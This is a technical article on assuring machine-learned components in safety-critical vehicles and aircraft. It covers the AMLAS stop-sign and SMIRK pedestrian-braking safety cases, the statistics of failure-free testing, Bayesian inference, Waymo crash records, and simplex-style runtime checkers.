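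The detector examines each camera frame separately, so it has many chances to find the same sign. From the frame rate and the way the car's decision software combines detections, engineers work out in how many frames the detector must succeed. They use the car's top speed and its braking distance in bad conditions to work out how early it must do so. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

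- Detection: when a stop sign on the car's planned path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it, in the correct location, in 95% of frames.
- False alarms: where there is no stop sign, the probability of reporting one must be below 1% in each frame.
- Position: the detector must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False alarms matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The detector also needs to locate signs correctly, because some apply only to certain traffic. If it misplaces a sign meant for vehicles leaving a motorway, the car might brake abruptly on the main carriageway.

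Neither publication gives the permitted number of misses or the calculation that produced the 95% figure, so readers cannot check whether it is high enough. The false-alarm limit also depends heavily on the decision software. At 10 frames per second, a rate of 1% would produce false alarms in 360 frames an hour, which is tolerable only if the car ignores isolated detections.

The wording of a requirement also needs care. In Hawkins's version, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. This probably means that the detector must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, but a tester could read it as allowing false alarms as long as their probability stays below 99%.

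### Translating the requirements into a score

For each frame, the detector outputs rectangular boxes around the objects it has found, each with a label and a confidence value. Testers compare each box with one that a person has drawn around the real sign, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

A perfect match scores 1. Testers count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. They can then calculate two further measures:

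precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all real signs

The car acts only on detections above a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold increases recall, because the detector finds more signs, but it usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes the results at all thresholds as the area under a graph of precision against recall, a number between 0 and 1. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this number over the types of object.

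Both publications replace the three allocated requirements with a single performance requirement, that the mAP for stop signs must be at least 0.90. A robustness requirement adds that the detector must reach this score throughout the following range of conditions:

| Feature | Variations |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
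| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

### Why a good score does not guarantee a safe detector

This translation is the weakest step in the example because a detector can score above 0.90 and still violate any of the three allocated requirements.

Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92% of frames and never raises a false alarm. Its average precision is 0.92, which passes. But it misses the sign in 8% of frames, and the detection requirement allows only 5%.

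Suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 100 without. A detector finds all 1,000 signs but reports a sign in 5 of the 100 empty frames. Its precision is 1,000 ÷ 1,005, or 99.5%, so its score is excellent. Yet its false-alarm rate in empty frames is 5%, five times the limit. The score depends on how many empty frames the testers happened to include, whereas a real car spends most of its time with no stop sign in view.

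The position requirement is in metres, but IoU measures overlap within the image. A box that lies inside the correct one and is 10% too narrow and 10% too short has an IoU of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above 0.5. If the car judges distance by the sign's apparent size, this box will make it place a sign that is 80 metres away at about 89 metres, an error of about 9 metres. The requirement allows an error of 1.2 metres.

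Paterson et al. and Hawkins recognise that the threshold of 0.90 needs justification. They call for the team to calculate distances from the images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the mAP requirement is no stricter than necessary, but the safety argument depends on the requirement being strict enough. For that, the team would have to show the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out also fails the mAP requirement. The undersized box above is a counterexample.

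Meeting the 95% requirement would not establish how many signs the car misses either, because missed frames tend to be consecutive. At worst, out of every 20 signs, the detector could find 19 in every frame and miss the other one entirely.

The team can avoid most of these problems by measuring the three allocated requirements directly, at the confidence threshold the car will use. Paterson and colleagues do some of this later in the example, when they compare candidate models on misses and false alarms and test the installed model. They also list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question. A sound safety case would rest on the direct measurements and treat mAP as a convenient summary.

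### Specifying and checking the data

Because the data serve as the model's specification, AMLAS calls for data requirements covering four properties. Relevance is how well the data match the vehicle and its surroundings, and accuracy is how correct the labels and measurements are. Balance concerns the number of examples of each type of object, and completeness concerns coverage of the operating conditions. The team in the example set five requirements and checked each one:

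| Property | Requirement | What the team found or did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images must represent those from the car's own camera | The team used a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
| Relevance | All signs must be ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team removed those with irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | The team trained the people who drew the boxes and checked a random sample |
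| Balance | Each type of sign must have the same number of images | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one type and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions | There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

Merging the wildlife warnings is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way, which is for the vehicle's safety engineers to decide. Hawkins reports that the team used simple mathematical models to add fog to images and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checked random samples. The evidence on heavy rain therefore depends partly on how closely the generated rain resembles real rain.

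Completeness is difficult even with a short list of conditions. The six features above allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins describes a data set of about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If evenly divided, that would be about 1,200 images per type, or fewer than one stop sign for each combination. Some combinations may be impossible in practice, but the team has to record in the safety case which ones it left out and why.

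The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and adjust the model on the development data, and use the internal test data to decide whether it is ready for release. They never see the verification data, which different people collect and keep for the final tests.

### Training and choosing the model

The developers start with a network that an autonomous truck already uses. It is a YOLO network, a widely used type of object detector. Reusing it saves a lot of computing, and they expect road scenes to look similar enough from a car and a truck. They record this and every later choice in a development log, with the reasons.

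The team then trains many candidate models, discards any that fail the internal tests, and chooses one with a good trade-off between misses and false alarms. A suitable candidate is Pareto optimal, meaning no other candidate does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. Several candidates may qualify, so the team must still judge whether a missed sign or a false alarm in a single frame is more dangerous.

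The log is the main evidence for the claim that the team developed the model appropriately. Like the tables of methods in IEC 61508, it helps show that the work was careful but doesn't establish a failure rate.

### Verifying it with independent data

Verification data should be realistic but difficult, so it does not need to be balanced. In the example, the testers add images from the extremes of each condition, and combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated vehicles have found hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. When they have no real photographs of a case, they alter existing ones.

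The testers expected fog to be the hardest condition for this car's sensors. They used DeepCert to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and Hawkins reports that the chosen model's mAP stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert can also sometimes prove that no haze below a given level will change how the network classifies a particular image. Such a proof applies only to the images in the test set and to that mathematical model of haze, and current proof techniques cannot handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

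To apply the haze result to real roads, the team still has to establish how far a driver can see at a haze level of 0.5, and that fog in the car's operational design domain (ODD) never gets thicker than that. If it does, Hawkins suggests limiting the system to lighter fog. Another stated aim was for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Neither publication reports how well people do on the same images, so the evidence does not yet show whether the detector meets that aim.

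### Deploying it in the car

Hawkins's example ends with verification, but Paterson and colleagues continue to installation. The car's computer is less powerful than the one used for training, so it needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's parameters less precisely. This can change the detector's output, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware and checks the results against the three allocated requirements.

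The team also keeps a log of assumptions, such as which camera the car uses and what conditions it will encounter. Software in the car monitors whether the detector still meets its requirements. If it does not, the car needs a safe response, such as switching to another component. Engineers periodically review whether the requirements themselves still suit the roads where the car drives.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

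The stop-sign example is spread over two short accounts and has no published test records. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete case. The team built an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published its code, data and safety case. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not invented it. They followed the 2021 version of the method and produced 34 artefacts for a single learned component.

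SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course, and if one is less than four seconds away, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" checks the result. The main part of the cage is an anomaly detector, a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images of pedestrians. It reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error suggests that the object is not a pedestrian. If the object passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

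The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver could still brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver could not prevent. Borg and colleagues call the second danger ghost braking, and the safety cage is meant to prevent it.

SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain (ODD) as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures, and the developers ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. They ran another 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as examples of objects that SMIRK should ignore. They trained the networks on three of the human figures, and a different company tested the networks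 on three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

Borg and colleagues adapted their requirements from an earlier safety case by Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They set separate limits for misses, false positives and position errors, which avoids much of the trouble with the stop-sign detector's single score. The largest position error in the independent tests was about 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The other main results were:

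| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages of correct detections are low given so few misses because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Many of the false positives were also less serious than the term suggests. A box around a real pedestrian counts as a false positive if its IoU is below 0.5, and most of the false positives that remained with the safety cage were boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been correct.

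### What the SMIRK results leave open

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. They published enough detail for readers to check this conclusion, and some of the results do not fully support it.

Without the safety cage, the network produced too many false positives. The cage solved this, but it increased the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, whom the network had almost always detected without the cage. The anomaly detector had trained only on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object.

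All the additional misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that range should show the worker. With the cage, SMIRK therefore missed the worker in roughly 8% of close images, which is above the 7% limit. The average of 3.2% hides this, even though SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, who were hardest for the network to detect, but they report no such check for the worker. These errors are more serious because the cage keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it.

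The limit on repeated misses is inconsistent too. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, while the table of results uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit. This may be a misprint, but an assessor would have to resolve the discrepancy before accepting the case.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it started braking for every pedestrian as soon as it could. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely slowed the car. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. Both scenarios passed because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts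 braking when a collision is imminent. The vehicle's own safety case has to address whether that makes the car safe enough.

The 25 scenarios that Borg and colleagues chose from 2,430 possible combinations cannot cover every pair of conditions, although the researchers state that they do. Pairing each of the six types of pedestrian with each of the five walking directions would alone take 30 scenarios. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in the more severe collision.

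Borg and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what someone puts there, so the network never had to distinguish pedestrians from the animals, bins and road signs of a real roadside. The simulated radar gave all pedestrians one signature and all shapes another, a simplification that may have affected the system tests. Industrial partners worried about liability, so the published case largely leaves out who contributed what. An assessor of a commercial safety case would normally want to know who was responsible for each piece of evidence.

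The safety case was large even though the ODD was so simple, and Borg and colleagues hoped that others would use it to study how a case can grow with its ODD. Some later projects have used the simulated scenarios for other purposes. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning to Enable Computationally Efficient Traffic Event Detection* (2024) combines them with recordings from real roads to test software that recognises when a pedestrian is crossing. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) judged that scenes with a single pedestrian did not represent city junctions well enough. They added 104 crossing patterns with up to three people from each side, and used them to classify real crossings on video. Neither project extends SMIRK's safety argument to busier roads, which would require new hazard analysis, requirements and tests, as well as new images.

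## How much can testing and operating experience prove?

SMIRK's test results measure its performance on a fixed set of simulated images. A safety case also needs a claim about how often a system will fail in service, and the most direct evidence for that claim is a long period of operation with few or no failures.

### How long must a system run without failing?

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every hour of use. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test is convincing if a system that only just misses the target would rarely pass it. Engineers often take "rarely" to mean 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence:

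(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The formula also applies to kilometres driven or demands on a safety function. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used it to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers. The table gives their result and three others.

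| Target | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| SIL 2: fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours | 3 million hours (about 340 years) |
| SIL 3: fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours | 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) |
| Fewer than one collision per 3.85 million km | About 11.5 million km |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles |

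A thousand identical machines could complete the SIL 2 test in about four months. For the last row, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Less severe events are easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

The 95% figure means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular system is safe. A system ten times better than the limit still has a 26% chance of failing the test because at least one failure occurs. If the plan allows one failure, the exposure needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and if it allows two, to about 6.3/p. Testers should fix the plan in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good makes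 a false pass more likely.

Estimating a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all got billions of miles by using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 3/p formula does not use that approximation.

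### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. If a company retrains its pedestrian detector halfway through, the kilometres before and after belong to two different systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a constant rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if an unchanged conventional safety subsystem prevents most accidents.

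The test conditions also have to represent the conditions in service. Eleven million kilometres on dry motorways are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform on wet city streets at night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

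Finally, the formula treats each hour or kilometre as an independent trial. A hundred cars that follow the same route every morning meet the same junctions and the same parked lorries, so their combined mileage provides less information than the same number of independent kilometres would. This problem is most severe for successive images from one camera.

### Why scores per frame mislead

The stop-sign detector has to succeed in 95% of frames, but it tends to miss a sign in several frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If instead one sign in a thousand is invisible to the detector in every frame, the car misses signs at least ten billion times as often.

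Adding frames doesn't solve this, because 10,000 frames showing 100 signs are closer to 100 observations than to 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one sign in a thousand, the team needs about 3,000 independently chosen signs with no complete miss. The labels must also be correct, since a labeling error can hide a miss.

### Deriving a model's error limit from a safety target

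*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the kind of calculation missing from the stop-sign example. Its example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign.

The pilots are the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a missing or false warning as a minor hazard, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The sign detector's share of this is 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. With an assumed two signs per flight, the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

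The detector has time to examine 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the probability of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, then:

probability of missing the sign = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At m = 0.124 the result equals the limit of one in 5,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about one in 20,000. He calculates that a team would need at least 26,393 independent test images to check that the true miss rate is close enough to the measured one.

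Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set requirements and says testers must not rely on it to verify that a detector meets them. His caution is justified. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in every image and misses each of the other signs in a random 9% of images. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement per image. But it misses at least 1% of signs completely, which is at least 50 times the limit.

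Testers therefore have to check Pai's separate requirement for whole taxi operations. By the 3/p formula, this check takes 15,000 independent approaches to a sign with no missed warnings. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images would cover only about 2,200 approaches. Pai's limits also leave out false alarms, which he says makes them too optimistic.

### Failure rates too low to test

A target of one in 5,000 is modest compared with aviation's best-known target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Testers with ten copies would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

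Butler and Finelli concluded that testing would still take too long if developers fixed each fault they found and extrapolated the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell as its developers removed six bugs. The trend suggested that removing 23 bugs would be enough to reach the target, but the last would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for five other programs.

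Testing is more feasible for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Some emergency shutdown functions are closer to this case than a camera system that processes ten images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate:

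probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 3 million such hours, enough to pass the SIL 2 test, the observer would give only even odds that the system will run for another 3 million hours without failing. To be much more confident, the observer would have to start with strong beliefs based on other evidence.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, but still highly recommends such testing when validating software at SIL 4. The tests can reveal that a system is much less reliable than its developers believe. Redundant designs can reduce the reliability that tests must demonstrate for each component.

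### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine road tests with other evidence, but standard methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors rarely know enough to justify a particular distribution, and when tests produce few or no failures, an arbitrary choice can largely determine the result.

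Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior distribution that fits them and gives the least favourable result. In their example, developers aim for a failure rate of at most ε, and the assessor's confidence before road testing that they have achieved it is θ. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p:

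confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just does so, and one that misses it is barely worse than p, so testing has the least chance of exposing it.

Suppose the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. The assessor only needs to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly at that limit has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the developers' goal has a 99% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, the formula puts confidence that it meets the limit at (0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. The 69 million miles are a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the car must drive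 476 million miles without a death to reach the same 95%.

The test can be shorter because the assessor is already 90% confident in the car's safety. A car no safer than human drivers would pass the 69-million-mile test almost half the time, so passing only raises that confidence to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that backs up the learned components. A good record with earlier products helps less. An observer with no other evidence would need to see eight successes in eight similar projects to be 90% confident in the ninth, according to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper. Each success would have to be a system that had actually proved this safe.

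With a single death, the 69 million miles needed under Zhao and colleagues' theorem rise to about 1.6 billion. Under the prior that is now least favourable, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so any death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

The method also applies to a new software version or a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor is 99% confident that it will be no less safe in another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. Even a small doubt about whether two places are alike can therefore cancel much of the benefit of earlier testing, which is one reason to build confidence in stages.

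Later work deals with weaknesses in the data. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the chance of a failure to depend on whether the previous run failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider logs that record errors but not their type. The type matters for a monitor that can stop a car, because a false alarm is very different from a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when trying to fill the gaps cautiously.

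### Extrapolating from near misses

Collisions are rare, but near misses are common enough to measure. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the most extreme observations so far to estimate the chance of even more extreme ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Traffic researchers apply it to measures such as time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

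Analysts first choose a threshold, such as one second, and collect every encounter that falls below it. They then fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these encounters fall below the threshold:

probability of falling at least y seconds below the threshold = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of the shortfall, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A collision corresponds to y = 1, because the time to collision has fallen from one second to zero.

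Suppose a fleet records 200 such near misses in a million kilometres, and σ is 0.15 seconds. The estimated collision rate then depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | About 300 million km |
| 0 | About 4 million km |
| 0.1 | About 0.8 million km |

With 200 near misses, an estimate of zero for ξ would be statistically compatible with both of the other values. Distinguishing an excellent car from a poor one would take far more data from the fleet.

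The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a car brakes slightly late for a pedestrian it has detected, but much less so when it never recognises the pedestrian, because its usual braking behaviour then has no bearing on the encounter. Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming this kind of continuity in software, where particular combinations of events cause failures without a gradual build-up of stress. Near misses are therefore better evidence that a fleet is getting worse than that its collision rate is very low.

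### When does simulation count as evidence?

By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Ten billion miles would be ample for the tests above if simulated miles were equivalent to real ones. But a simulator can only reveal failures that its models can reproduce:

failure rate on the road = rate of failures the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures it cannot

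More simulation reduces the uncertainty about the first term but doesn't change the second. For example, SMIRK's simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, so no number of runs could have shown whether real radar detects some people poorly.

Simulation is most efficient when engineers concentrate on rare, dangerous situations and then correct for how often these occur. Suppose someone runs into the road ahead of a car once in 100,000 km. Engineers simulate 1,000 such encounters, and the car hits the person in two. The estimated rate of these collisions is 0.002 per 100,000 km, or one in 50 million km. Random driving would take 100 million km to produce as many encounters. However, the result depends on the estimate of how often people run into the road. If the true figure is three times as high, the collision rate is also three times as high.

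To make simulation credible, a team can repeat a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track and compare the results. It should compare both the detector's errors and how realistic the images look to people. If the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in real fog but 1% in simulated fog, the simulation is too easy. A stricter check is to use the simulation to predict the results of new track tests before running them. The comparison supports claims only about conditions similar to those the team checked, so the safety case should list those conditions.

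Even road data can depend on simulation. If a monitor stops the car and nothing happens, engineers need to know whether there would have been a crash without it. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers have to reconstruct this from the recorded data, including how other road users might have reacted, and that the answer depends on the model they use. A failure found in an imperfect simulator is worth investigating, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence.

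### What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Driverless taxis have now travelled far enough to be compared directly with human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the difference between its number of crashes and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The table gives the crash counts implied by these differences. Waymo shows confidence intervals only as graphs, so the table uses Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact.

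| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reductions vary by type of crash. Crashes at intersections that set off an airbag fell by 95%, but those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 41%. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

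In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent analysis titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. IIHS gives no confidence interval for that reduction, but 64 crashes, compared with the 200 expected at the human rate, imply a range of roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

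These intervals cover only chance variation, and the larger uncertainties concern the comparison itself. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. IIHS found it difficult to decide which minor crashes to count, but the difference would disappear only if its researchers had wrongly excluded about two thirds of the relevant Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain some of the variation between cities.

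A few missing police reports would also noticeably change the percentage for serious injuries, because there are only three confirmed cases. Waymo takes these cases from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises two further objections to the IIHS comparison. The first is that Waymo did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of police-reported crashes involving human drivers happen there. This objection does not apply to Waymo's own benchmark, which excludes freeways, but neither study provides evidence about freeway driving. The second is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Empty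 seats cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

Streetsblog also argues that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its system with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulated conflicts, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Even if excluding impaired drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes, Waymo's three would still be about 90% below that number.

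The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths, and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. A test plan that allowed for one death would have required about 435 million miles. The US fatality rate also covers motorcycles, lorries and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. The miles span several years of software changes, so they are better evidence of Waymo's record as a developer than of the safety of its latest version.

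Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then uses its crash record to check those decisions afterward.

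## Can system design reduce how far the learned component must be trusted?

Testing alone cannot show that a learned component fails less than once in millions of hours. Designers can instead arrange the system so that the component can fail more often without hurting anyone. They can put a conventional safety function around it, let a simple program overrule it, run several different components side by side, or monitor its operating conditions. Each arrangement shifts part of the safety argument onto something else, which then needs its own evidence.

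### A conventional guard around the equipment

The simplest approach keeps the learned component out of the safety function. For example, a neural network might control how a robot arm moves, while a separate system, built under IEC 61508, cuts the power if the arm exceeds a speed or force limit, whatever the network does. If the separation is complete, the network is at usage level D in TR 5469. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum make the general case for such separation in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

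The same idea works in a car with an attentive driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW and its partners assured the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The paper begins with a simpler system that only keeps the car in its lane. A driver cannot counteract extreme steering even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing it is an ASIL D requirement. A limiter that needs no cameras can meet this requirement by capping the steering force.

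Below the cap, the system can still drift out of the lane, but the driver can correct that. In this example, one such drift per 1,000 hours is acceptable. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. The argument does not work for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its driver may be looking elsewhere, so the system has to prevent moderate steering errors too.

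### A simple checker for a complex planner

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described what engineers now call the simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the version for learned components, which works as follows:

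1. A learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. If so, a switch passes the action on.
4. If not, the verified controller takes over, for example by braking.

A sorting program shows why this can work. Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. If a fast but unreliable program returns a wrong result, a slow, verified one can sort the list again, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

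Car engineers use a similar pattern called doer/checker, in which a complex planner drives and a simple checker can veto its plans. One check that Werling and colleagues use is whether the car can stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle:

safe distance = v² ÷ (2a) + v × T + margin

Here v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and T is the reaction delay. With braking at 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of 1 metre, the car needs about 29 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 6 metres from 20 km/h. A few lines of code can check this distance for any planner.

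In principle, developers could then retrain the planner without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such checkers does not meet the conditions for doing so. For example, developers may have used only the old planner's plans to measure how often the checker misses a dangerous plan. That rate may not hold after retraining, because the new planner may make different mistakes and the checker may be worse at catching them.

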